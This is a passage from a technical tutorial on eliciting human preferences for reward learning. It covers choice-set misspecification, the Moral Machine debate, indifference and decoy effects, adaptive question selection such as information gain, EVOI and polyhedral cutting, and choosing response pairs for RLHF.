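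Besides asking for diverse options, researchers can filter out similar ones. *CommunityBench* (2026) built option sets from Reddit comments and rejected candidates too similar to those already chosen.

### What else the person could have done

A comparison states its options, but a demonstration or an instruction does not. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices from an option set, which may be implicit. To use the choice as evidence, a robot needs to know the set C and what each option c would lead the robot to do, written ψ(c). The chance of each choice then follows Luce's rule:

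P(c from C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / (sum of exp(β r(ψ(c′))) over every c′ in C),

where r is the person's reward function and β again measures her accuracy.

Suppose someone switches off a robot as it heads towards a vase. Her only other option was to do nothing and let it continue. Her choice is therefore a comparison between two trajectories, and evidence that she prefers the one that stops short of the vase.

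The same reasoning helps a robot interpret instructions. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. Even an untouched carpet can reveal a preference if people could have walked across it and evidently went around. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the type of feedback a person gives is also a choice. A person who switches a robot off when she could have corrected its path probably thought that a correction would not be enough.

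All these inferences depend on the denominator of the formula, which includes the options the person didn't choose. The robot usually has to guess what those options were.

### When the robot guesses wrong

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain one with more peanuts. She notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

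The error can grow quickly. Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 90% chance that she prefers the plain pack, by 2 units of utility, and a 10% chance that she prefers the flashy one by the same amount. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first kind of shopper would buy the flashy pack 12% of the time and the second kind 88%. After one purchase of the flashy pack, the robot thinks there is a 45% chance that she prefers it, and after two purchases, an 86% chance. If the robot knew that she had noticed only the flashy pack, the probability would stay at 10%, because either kind of shopper would have bought it.

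Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on small grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route she was considering, while the robot made a wrong assumption about which routes those were. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the true set:

| Best route in either set | Routes the robot assumes she considered | Average loss |
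|---|---|---|
| She considered it | Too few | 0.04 |
| She considered it | Too many | −0.04 |
| She considered it | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| Only the robot considered it | Too many | 0.228 |
| Only the robot considered it | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The first three errors are harmless on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that if she would demonstrate the same route from either set, swapping the true set with the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. Individual errors still matter, and in the third row they ranged from a gain of 1.1 to a loss of 1.2.

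The last error can lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person prefers. In one example, the person considers only two bad routes and demonstrates the one that crosses slightly less lava. The robot leaves out the route she rejected and assumes that she could have taken several shorter ones with less lava. Her route is the worst of the options in this assumed set, so the robot infers that she likes long routes through lava. The same reversal happens with the shopper's peanuts, because the only pack she noticed was the worse of the two that the robot assumed she saw.

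Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large option set, which is more likely to include whatever the person rejected. This is risky when people overlook options. The robot misjudged the shopper because it assumed she had considered a pack she never noticed. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot wrongly assumed the person had also considered one that avoided the lava, and lost 0.666 as a result.

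A better approach is to find out what the person saw. A travel website, for example, can record which flights appeared on her screen. If the robot can't find out, it can average over what she might have seen. In the peanut example, if the robot assumes a 50% chance that she noticed both packs, one purchase raises the probability that she prefers the flashy one from 10% to 16%, not to 45%.

### When the answer people want is missing

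The designer of a query knows which options were offered, but those options may leave out the answer the person would have given. The best-known dispute about this concerns the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. Each decision was a choice between two outcomes, and the site collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people. People tended to spare the young over the old, women over men, and people of high social status over those of low status.

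Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the US and the UK how self-driving cars should be programmed. Some had to choose between saving men and saving women, and 87.7% of them chose women. Others could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% of them did.

These results are compatible, because a person can rank equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men third. The forced choice reveals only the order of the last two. A regulator who took the 87.7% as support for programming cars to favour women would adopt a policy that almost nobody chose when equal treatment was available.

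The Moral Machine's creators, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, argue in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that users could have expressed a preference for equality by ignoring a characteristic. Each scenario varied at least two things, so someone who thought age shouldn't count could decide on other grounds. If millions had done so, age would have had no effect on the results. This is true, but it would have been hard for users, who had to work out a consistent policy and apply it without being able to state it.

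They also object that the other two answers contained the word "kill" but the new option, "treat equally", did not. Bigman and Gray had tested this in a second study by offering a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The new wording lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted them to ignore social status. The exception was the question about obeying the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who did.

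Awad and colleagues' best evidence comes from 585,531 Moral Machine users who adjusted sliders after making their decisions. Each characteristic had its own slider, with a midpoint that meant equal treatment. Most preferences matched the earlier results. Users still strongly favoured younger people, for example, and equality was the most common answer on gender and fitness. The only clear gap was on social status, where users' decisions had favoured high-status people but their most common slider answer was equality.

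The slider results are weaker evidence than they appear, because each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier decisions, so leaving it alone counted as agreement. More than 99% of users moved at least one of the nine sliders, but only 190,862 moved the least-used one. Awad and colleagues report a similar pattern among users who did move each slider, but the starting position could have influenced them too. The dispute over age remains open, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. On social status, both sides' evidence shows that the forced choices were a poor guide to the policy people wanted.

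"Treat equally" also doesn't determine who dies. As Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) note in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, it only rules out deciding by gender. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, it could choose at random or stay on course. Both rules ignore gender, but choosing at random gives each person an even chance, while staying on course always kills the woman. When Paulo and colleagues offered people specific rules like these, they found that people mainly preferred impartiality, and that staying on course was a more attractive way to achieve it than choosing at random.

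Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) found robust support for a random rule that gives passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival when a car must sacrifice either one person or many. In Bigman and Gray's study, by contrast, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the difference, but a designer shouldn't assume that people who choose "equal" have the same rule in mind.

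### "About equal" and "neither"

People may also be unable to choose because the options seem equally good. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, where a forced answer would be nearly random.

They add an "about equal" answer to the Bradley-Terry model. Let D be the utility of A minus that of B, and let δ describe how large a difference has to be before the person notices it. Then

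P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − D)),

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + D)),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

With δ = 1, a person says "about equal" 46% of the time when the utilities are the same and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. The answer therefore gives evidence of how strong a preference is, whereas a plain comparison gives that evidence only through the person's mistakes.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the "about equal" option with simulated people on four robot tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets. It consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) compared using these answers with discarding them. Using them improved learning on three of the tasks and made very little difference on the fourth.

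The simulated people followed the formula, with a known δ. Real people might also choose "about equal" because they are tired or the choice is unpleasant, and the formula would treat their reluctance as indifference. A follow-up question, "Which would you pick if you had to?", would help. It would also have let the Moral Machine's users endorse equal treatment and still say whom they would save if equality were impossible.

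A "neither" option lets the designer measure how good the responses are compared with rejecting both. Suppose response A has a utility of 1, while response B and rejecting both each have a utility of 0. Under Luce's rule, 21% of people choose neither. If A and B both become worse by 3, 84% do. In a forced choice, without the "neither" option, 73% pick A in both cases, so the designer can't tell a good pair of responses from a bad one.

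An opt-out is more useful if people can say what they wanted instead. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues asked about 200 people in each country to judge sets of responses and invited them to describe an alternative when none fitted. Participants also wrote their ideal responses to four more prompts. These answers helped the researchers decide which differences in values to include in the main survey.

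### When a third option changes the choice between two

Adding an option can also change how people choose between the existing ones. Luce's rule doesn't allow for this. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B cancels the denominator:

P(A from S) / P(B from S) = exp(u(A) − u(B)).

The ratio of how often people choose A to how often they choose B is the same for every option set that contains both. If people choose A and B equally often, a third option should take the same share of choices from each.

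Suppose flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, flight B costs $260 and takes three, and travellers split evenly between them. This implies that they value an hour at $30. Now add flight C, which costs $280 and takes three and a half hours. It is worse than B on both price and time but still faster than A. Few people want C, but adding it tends to make B look better and raise B's share of the choices. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this decoy effect in 1982. If the shares become 36% for A, 60% for B and 4% for C, a travel assistant using Luce's rule treats the change as a real difference in utility and concludes that an hour is worth more than $30.

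The compromise effect is a tendency to choose the middle option. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported in 1992 that people split evenly between cameras priced at about $170 and $240. When another group could also choose a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 one and 22% the $170 one. The effect may also have influenced Zhang and colleagues' survey, which offered a balanced response between two opposing ones. If so, some people who scored near the middle have stronger values than their choices suggest.

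It is less clear how often decoys matter outside the laboratory. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the effect was common when numbers described the options but mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products. Decoys are therefore more likely to influence choices in a table of fares and flight times than in a set of chatbot responses.

Near-duplicates are a more obvious danger with chatbots. Imagine someone who has no preference between religious and secular answers and sees one religious response and three almost identical secular ones. If she first picks a kind of answer and then a response, she chooses the religious one half the time. Under Luce's rule, four equally good responses would each be chosen 25% of the time. A designer who applies the rule will therefore wrongly infer that she prefers the religious response and would choose it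 over any one of the secular ones 75% of the time.

Researchers often turn a choice from four responses into three comparisons, in which the chosen response beats each of the others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* did this to get 9,432 pairs from 3,144 choices in Community Alignment. The conversion assumes that the chosen response would probably also beat each rejected one if only those two were shown. A designer can test this by showing some people just two responses and others the same two alongside different sets of other responses.

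## Choosing the next question for one person

Even with well-designed option sets, a fixed list of questions wastes a person's time. Once the travel assistant's user has agreed to pay $32 to save an hour, asking whether she would pay $16 teaches it very little. An adaptive procedure uses each answer to choose the next question:

1. Hold a posterior over the person's possible utility functions.
2. Score every question that could come next.
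3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Update the posterior with Bayes' rule.
5. Stop if no further question is worth asking. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The methods differ mainly in how they score questions. Finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general, so most methods pick the question that scores best on its own. Bıyık and colleagues prove that when the score is information gain, choosing about 2.3 times as many questions one at a time provides at least 90% of the information in the best fixed list.

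### Volume removal and information gain

Many robotics researchers have used a score called volume removal. When a person gives answer q to question Q, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each utility function by the chance that someone with that function would give that answer. Before rescaling, the total probability falls from 1 to P(q), the overall chance of the answer. Averaged over the possible answers, the fall is

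volume removed = 1 − (sum of P(q)² over every answer q).

Bıyık and colleagues show that this score has a serious flaw, because a question that reveals nothing about a person's values can get the highest possible score. With K options, the chances P(q) add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K, and the score can't exceed 1 − 1/K. It reaches that maximum when every answer is equally likely. This happens if the K options are identical, since a person then picks each with probability 1/K whatever she values. Volume removal has worked in practice only because the search for the highest score usually gets stuck on some other question first.

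Information gain avoids the flaw. It can be written as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w),

where w is a possible utility function and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, H is −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …). The first term measures how unsure the system is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be herself. The best questions have answers that the system can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

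Suppose two equally likely types of user favour opposite options. The system gives each answer a 50% chance, so its uncertainty is 1 bit in every row below.

| Options | Chance that each type picks her favourite | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | 90% | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| Slightly different | 60% | 0.5 | 0.03 bits |
| Identical | No favourite | 0.5 | 0 bits |

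If a person picks her favourite option 90% of the time, the uncertainty in her choice is 0.47 bits, so her answer provides 0.53 bits of information about her preferences. If she picks it only 60% of the time, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits, and it would take at least 19 such answers to provide as much information as one answer at 90%. Volume removal nevertheless scores the two questions equally.

Bıyık and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the next question, information gain and volume removal, on four simulated robot tasks, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. The system learned the reward faster with information gain on every task. Information gain also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, though only slightly fewer than random questions.

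They then recruited 15 people for driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a mixed order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs of options that people couldn't tell apart. In the two simulations, people also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the information-gain questions. The study shows that information gain beats volume removal with real people, but it didn't include random questions, so it doesn't show how much better careful selection is than random choice.

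Comparisons are a slow way to start, because a choice between two options supplies at most one bit of information. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, therefore begin with demonstrations, which give the robot a rough idea of the whole reward function, and then use comparisons to refine it. They prove that this order yields the most information, because the robot can use the demonstrations to choose its questions but can't control what people demonstrate. Demonstrations can also mislead the robot; for example, the paper cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

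### Questions that could change the decision

Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty, even about matters that make no difference to the decision. The expected value of information counts only improvements in the decision:

EVOI(Q) = sum over answers q of P(q) × (best average utility after q) − (best average utility now).

In the travel assistant's single booking, arriving an hour earlier costs $20 more, and v, the value of an hour, could be anywhere from $0 to $64. The average v is $32, so without asking anything the assistant should book the faster flight, which is better by an average of $12. The table compares three questions the assistant could ask, assuming error-free answers. The last column uses minimax regret, which is explained below.

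| "Would you pay this much more to arrive an hour earlier?" | Information gain | EVOI | Worst regret left after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.90 bits | $3.13 | $0 |
| $32 | 1 bit | $2.00 | $12 |
| $48 | 0.81 bits | $0 | $20 |

The $48 question has no value for this decision. After a yes, the assistant books the faster flight. After a no, v averages $24, which is still more than $20, so it books the same flight. The $20 question has the most value because either answer settles which flight to book.

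Minimax regret applies the same idea without probabilities. The designer only has to say which utility functions are still possible. The regret of an option is the utility lost by choosing it instead of the best one, and the system recommends the option whose largest possible regret is smallest:

minimax regret = min over x of [ max over w of ( max over y of u(y, w) − u(x, w) ) ],

where x and y are options and w is any utility function that fits the answers so far. Booking the faster flight could cost the user up to $20, if her time is worth nothing. Booking the slower one could cost her up to $44, if an hour is worth $64. So the assistant books the faster flight, with a regret of at most $20. It then scores each question by the regret that would remain after the least helpful answer. A no to $32 would leave v between $0 and $32, and the assistant would switch to the slower flight, risking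 $12.

Checking every question this way takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut, the current-solution strategy, asks the person to compare the recommended option with the one that could beat it by the most. Here, that is the $20 question, which asks her to choose between the two flights. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, describe the shortcut as effective in practice, though it has no strong guarantee. They consider the handling of wrong answers to be the main weakness of minimax regret, since a single mistake can rule out the person's true utility function.

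Both scores depend on the options available now. If the user says they would pay $20 and tomorrow's faster flight costs $40 more, v could be anywhere from $20 to $64, and the assistant's worst-case regret is again at least $20 whichever flight it books. For this reason, Zilberstein and colleagues, who wanted weights that would still apply after today's transplant policies change, chose not to rely on regret.

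### Recommending and asking with the same list

When a website shows a guest several hotels at once, it recommends them and also gets information about her preferences from her choice. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that if people choose without error, the best set of k options to recommend is also the best set to ask about, as measured by expected value of information (EVOI). Under that condition, the website doesn't have to choose between showing hotels she will probably like and showing hotels that would reveal more about her preferences but might waste her time.

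The proof compares a set's value as a recommendation with its value as a question. Its value as a recommendation is the average utility of the option she picks from it. Its value as a question is the average utility of the option that looks best in the whole catalogue after the system learns from her pick. The value as a question is at least as high, because the system can always give her what she picked.

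If we replace each option in any set with the best one in the catalogue for the people who would pick it, the new set includes the item the system would have recommended to a person after seeing her pick from the old set. She can choose that item or one she likes better, so the new set's value as a recommendation is at least the old set's value as a question. No set can therefore be worth more as a question than the best recommendation set is worth as a recommendation.

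Suppose 60% of guests want a beach hotel and 40% want a city hotel, and each guest gets a utility of 10 from the kind she wants and 0 from the other. Every beach hotel then has an average utility of 6 and every city hotel 4, so a list of the two highest-scoring hotels contains two beach hotels and has an average utility of 6. A list with one of each has a utility of 10 because every guest can choose the kind she wants, and her choice shows which kind that is.

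The result also holds when people err at a fixed rate, if the designer can show fewer than k options. Under Luce's rule, the best recommendation set is nearly as good as the best question, and Viappiani and Boutilier calculate how much worse it can be. The result also makes good questions easier to compute, because finding a good recommendation set takes less work than calculating EVOI directly. But it covers only choices from the catalogue and looks only one question ahead. A designer who can invent hypothetical hotels, or who wants to learn the whole utility function, may find a better question.

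### Cutting down the possible weights

If utility is linear, choosing the next question becomes a geometry problem. With three features, the possible weights form a triangle, since they are non-negative and add up to 1. The weights that would make a person indifferent between A and B form a line across the triangle, and her answer rules out everything on one side of it. With more features, the triangle becomes a many-sided solid called a polyhedron, and the line becomes a plane.

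Olivier Toubia and colleagues introduced the polyhedral method for conjoint analysis in 2003. It takes the region of weights that fit the person's answers so far and finds its analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of the distances to the region's sides. It then looks for two products that someone with those central weights would value about equally. The plane of weights that make the two products equally good should also cut across the region's longest axis.

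Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, point out that nobody had proved that this method always narrows the region to a single point. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, leaving the region thin in one direction and long in another. Their version first chooses one cut for each dimension, all at right angles to one another, and then constructs a pair of products to match each cut. They prove that every round of cuts reduces the region's diameter by at least a fixed proportion. In their tests with linear utilities, it converged about as well as the original method, so the main benefit is the guarantee. Both methods assume people never make mistakes.

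Zilberstein and colleagues wanted both speed and a guarantee, so their algorithm for the transplant study has two phases. The first makes at most 30 cuts through the analytic centre. To construct a question, it starts with an outcome whose scores are proportional to the current estimate of the weights. It then moves both ways from that outcome along the direction in which the remaining weights vary most. This gives two outcomes that are a set distance apart but equally good on the current estimate.

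Cutting can stall before the estimate is accurate enough, and the second phase, called sieving, then takes over. It relies on a convenient fact about linear utility. Among outcomes whose squared scores add up to 1, a person's favourite has scores proportional to her weights, so finding the favourite also finds the weights. The algorithm starts with a fine grid of such outcomes, several million of them in the transplant study, and discards those that the first phase has already ruled out. It then repeats three steps:

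- Draw a small random sample of the remaining outcomes.
- Ask the person enough comparisons to sort the sample from best to worst.
- Discard every outcome that this order proves to be worse than the best one in the sample.

The last step needs no questions. If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she must also prefer X to any outcome obtained by subtracting a positive combination of X − Y and Y − Z from X. In the basic version of the method, each round is expected to discard at least half the remaining outcomes.

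With d objectives and a largest acceptable error of ε, any method needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). Zilberstein and colleagues prove that theirs needs, on average, no more than the order of

d² log²(1/ε) × log(d log(1/ε)),

plus the questions in the first phase. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they describe how the number of questions grows but can't predict how many a person will face.

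The researchers ran simulations with six objectives. Random questions failed to reach the target accuracy within 250 questions. Sieving alone needed more than 100 when the target was strict, and cutting alone needed up to about 50. Combining the two took fewer questions than either alone, and fewer than minimax regret. The combination performed about as well as attribute-wise binary search, a 2024 method with a better theoretical bound.

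When the simulated people made mistakes, the combined method had 30% less error than attribute-wise binary search. It allows for mistakes by keeping any weights that contradict an answer by no more than a tolerance, δ. Even so, at the highest noise level the researchers could say only that its error stayed below 0.35, when the target was 0.05. Sieving can also magnify small mistakes, because it adds up the differences between many pairs. The researchers suggest limiting how many differences it combines, although it would then discard fewer outcomes in each round.

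The simulated people erred only when two outcomes were within δ of each other in utility. With a cutting method, a real person who clicks the wrong button on an easy question can permanently eliminate her true weights. A Bayesian update, as in the travel example, only makes those weights less probable, so later answers can make them more probable again. Cutting methods suit careful respondents and designers who need a guarantee, but a posterior seems safer for anyone else.

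### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

When a system's starting beliefs come from demonstrations, errors in the demonstrations affect which questions it asks. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee. She concentrates on keeping the cup away from a laptop and pays little attention to how close it passes to a person. The robot may infer with some confidence that she doesn't mind the cup being near people, and then waste its first questions correcting that belief.

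Merker and colleagues use an existing method to sort the features into those she taught well, those she neglected and those that don't matter, such as the distance to an apple on the table. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that the weights of the irrelevant ones are near zero. Its remaining uncertainty is then mostly about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about them without any special instruction.

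The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks her to focus on them. To interpret her answers, it uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each feature l has its own attention level, β:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sum over l of β_l × w_l × (a_l − b_l)))).

Here w_l is the feature's weight, and a_l and b_l are the two options' scores on it. If β_l is zero, she ignored the feature, and her answer gives no evidence about its weight.

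In simulations, the corrected starting beliefs increased the robot's reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary information gain. The largest improvement was 30.8%. Directing attention had mixed results. When the person had neglected only one feature, it helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. Someone who looks only at the cup's distance from people can show that she wants it further from them, but not how much closer to the laptop she would let it go in exchange.

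Twelve people then tried every combination of ordinary or corrected beliefs, with and without the explanation. After ten questions, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The explanations also made the questions easier, but people didn't significantly prefer having them, and one participant said she liked balancing the features herself.

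The researchers told the participants what the robot should do and showed them examples, so the study measured how well people could communicate a given goal. The researchers also told the robot which feature had been neglected instead of having it infer this. When a person is expressing her own values, an instruction to focus on one feature might change how much weight she gives it.

### When to stop

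Each scoring rule suggests a point at which to stop asking:

- **Information gain:** stop when the best question's gain, minus its cost, is negative.
- **Expected value of information:** stop when the best question is worth less than the trouble of answering it. In the flight example, that means booking without asking if a question bothers the user by more than $3.13.
- **Minimax regret:** stop when the largest possible loss from the recommended option falls below a threshold.
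- **Cutting planes:** stop when the remaining region of weights is small enough.

The penalty for asking a question can reflect its difficulty as well as the time it takes. In one version, Bıyık and colleagues assign a smaller penalty to a pair of options that differ mainly in one feature, because such pairs may be easier to interpret. A designer who uses information gain has to express these penalties in bits, which is harder to do sensibly than expressing them in dollars.

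Bıyık and colleagues prove that their information-gain rule for when to stop asking questions is optimal, arguing that questions overlap in what they reveal and so become less informative on average. But the proof compares stopping only with lists of questions fixed in advance, and a plan that adapts to the answers can do better. Suppose a guest is equally likely to want a beach hotel or a city hotel, and each kind comes in two equally likely varieties. Asking "Beach or city?" gets a correct answer 90% of the time and supplies 0.53 bits of information. Asking "Quiet or lively?" about beach hotels always gets a correct answer from beach lovers but a random one from city lovers, so it supplies only 0.5 bits if asked first. The matching question about city hotels also supplies 0.5 bits.

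If a question must supply more than 0.6 bits to be worth asking, a system that follows the rule asks nothing. But once the guest has said "beach", the quiet-or-lively question supplies 0.9 bits. The two questions together supply 1.43 bits, which is more than the 1.2 bits needed to justify asking both.

The same problem affects EVOI, even with a fixed list. If a flight is worth booking only for someone who cares about both speed and legroom, learning about either one alone may not change the booking, although learning about both would. Checking pairs of questions before stopping would catch such cases but would require more computation.

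Users can also leave at any time. Viappiani and Boutilier's result is useful here, because a website that asks questions by showing good recommendations may have shown a user something she likes before she leaves.

### When adaptive questions mislead

An adaptive method uses earlier answers to choose the next question, so it can go wrong if those answers are unreliable. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that this risk is particularly high for moral questions, because people may work out what they think as they answer. They cite a study in which people chose between kidney patients 60 times a day for ten days. The weights many people gave to the patients' features changed considerably from one day to the next. When a comparison was repeated, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the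 time in some cases, and more often when they found the comparison difficult.

Keswani and colleagues simulated people who had these problems and compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One chose questions by information gain, and the other chose the pairs that were hardest for the current model to separate. Each method used up to 50 questions.

Some simulated people switched to new preference weights partway through the interview. With five features, information gain overtook random questions again within about 20 questions of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse.

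Other simulated people followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over 50, but the system assumed a linear utility. The adaptive methods then had little or no advantage, and with few features they could do worse than choosing questions at random. They also lost their advantage when people relied on many features that the system didn't know about.

The advantage of choosing questions by information gain depended heavily on the source of noise in people's answers. This method still beat choosing questions at random when people had stable weights but sometimes misjudged which option was better. If their weights varied from one question to the next, the two methods did about equally well at almost every level of variation.

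The results for changing preferences partly reflect a weakness in the model rather than in adaptive questioning. All three methods gave old answers as much weight as new ones when estimating the person's preferences, even after she had changed her mind. A model that gradually discounted old answers might recover faster, but Keswani and colleagues didn't test one.

Random questions can also reveal problems with the model. A designer could start with a few practice questions, mix some random comparisons into the interview, and repeat one or two early questions at the end. If the model predicts the random comparisons badly, or the person reverses her early answers, more adaptive questions probably won't help until the designer changes the model.

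### Near the boundary, but easy

Cutting methods choose options that are equally good on the system's current estimate, while Bıyık and colleagues warn against options that the person finds equally good. The two are compatible because a person can have a clear preference between options that the system estimates to be equally good.

Suppose the travel assistant assigns equal probability to its user valuing an hour at $22 or at $42. Each offer in the table costs $32 per hour saved, halfway between the two values. Assume that she values three hours three times as much as one, that her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that she picks the better option 90% of the time when it leaves her $10 better off than the other.

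| Offer | What she gains or loses by accepting | Chance of a correct answer (Bradley-Terry) | Information gain (Bradley-Terry) | Information gain (fixed 10% error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes for $3.20 | $1 | 55% | 0.01 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1 hour for $32 | $10 | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 3 hours for $96 | $30 | 99.9% | 0.98 bits | 0.53 bits |

If her error rate is fixed, only the price per hour matters, and the assistant can use whichever offer is most convenient. If she makes more mistakes when less is at stake, it should keep the same price per hour and make the offer larger. Zilberstein and colleagues follow this advice when they set a distance between two outcomes that look equally good on the current estimate. But enlarging an offer has limits, because few flights save three hours and she may value the third hour less than the first. As the assistant's estimate improves,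 the remaining possible values of v get closer together, so questions that distinguish them become harder, and the assistant should eventually stop asking.

Enlarging the offer doesn't help if her value of time varies from moment to moment. She accepts any of the three offers whenever an hour feels worth more than $32, so she is equally inconsistent about all of them. This may help explain why information gain did so poorly in Keswani and colleagues' simulations with varying weights.

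The assistant can repeat a few offers to find out which kind of noise affects her answers. If her answers become more consistent as the offers get larger, her mistakes depend on what is at stake. If they don't, the assistant can try prices far from her usual limit, such as $5 or $100 an hour. A fixed error rate would still produce occasional odd answers at those prices, but modest changes in how she values her time would not.

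## Choosing which model responses to have compared

The travel assistant can wait for each answer before choosing its next question. A developer training a language model usually sends annotators thousands of comparisons at once, because coordinating them is expensive. The developer also has far more comparisons to choose from. Eight responses to a prompt make 28 possible pairs, so 1,000 prompts give 28,000. Generating the responses costs little, but someone has to spend time labeling each pair.

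Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, say that developers commonly generate a few responses to each prompt and have either one pair or every pair labelled. They propose generating many more responses and paying for labels only on the most useful pairs. The developer then has to estimate how useful a comparison would be before anyone makes it.

### The information in one comparison

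Suppose that reward is linear in the features of a response, which here are numbers that a language model computes as it reads the text. Let w be the list of weights and z the list of differences between the features of responses A and B, so that the weighted sum w·z is the difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that someone prefers A is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·z)).

Let a be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 if she picks B. The logarithm of the probability of her answer is a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the weights is (a − p)z. The slope shows how strongly her answer pulls the estimated weights, and in which direction. The Fisher information is the average of this slope multiplied by itself. Since the average of (a − p)² is p(1 − p), the comparison contributes

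p(1 − p) × zzᵀ.

Here zzᵀ is the outer product of z with itself, a table whose entry in row i and column j is zᵢzⱼ. The tables from separate comparisons add up to an information matrix. With enough comparisons, the inverse of that matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the estimated weights.

The factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given response wins, is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and about 0.01 when one wins 99% of the time. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues conclude that a comparison is informative if the responses' features differ a lot and the answer isn't nearly certain. The best pairs have large differences that roughly cancel, as when one response is more accurate and the other is much easier to follow.

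A developer can't simply pick the pairs with the highest individual scores, however, because they may all measure the same thing. Imagine that the features are accuracy and warmth. In some pairs, one response is better on both by 1, so z = (1, 1). In others, each response is better on one, so z = (1, −1). If both weights are close to zero, every answer is nearly a coin flip and every comparison has a factor of 0.25. With 100 labels, the typical errors are:

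| Pairs with z = (1, 1) | Pairs with z = (1, −1) | Error in the sum of the weights | Error in their difference | Determinant of the information matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.20 | Unlimited | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 225 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 625 |

In the first row, the labels show only the combined value of accuracy and warmth, just as the traveller's choices showed only the combined value of speed and comfort when the faster flight was always on the nicer airline.

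### D-optimal design

D-optimal design chooses the set of comparisons that maximises the determinant of the information matrix. The weights that remain plausible after the answers form an ellipsoid. Its volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, so D-optimal design makes it as small as possible. In the example, the even split gives an ellipsoid with 40% less volume than the 90–10 split does.

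The calculation needs p, which depends on the weights the developer is trying to learn. Some methods avoid this by dropping p(1 − p) and using only zzᵀ. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the result may not be optimal. Their method estimates the weights, chooses some comparisons, and updates the estimate from the answers before choosing more.

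Making the ellipsoid small is a reasonable aim for someone who wants to know the weights. But a developer wants a good language model, and some errors in the weights hardly change its responses.

### Judging the comparisons by the trained model

Han and colleagues instead choose comparisons to improve the final model. They assume the developer trains it with DPO, which starts from the usual objective in RLHF:

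average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model).

The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. If π₀(y) is the starting model's chance of writing response y, the best model under this objective writes it with probability

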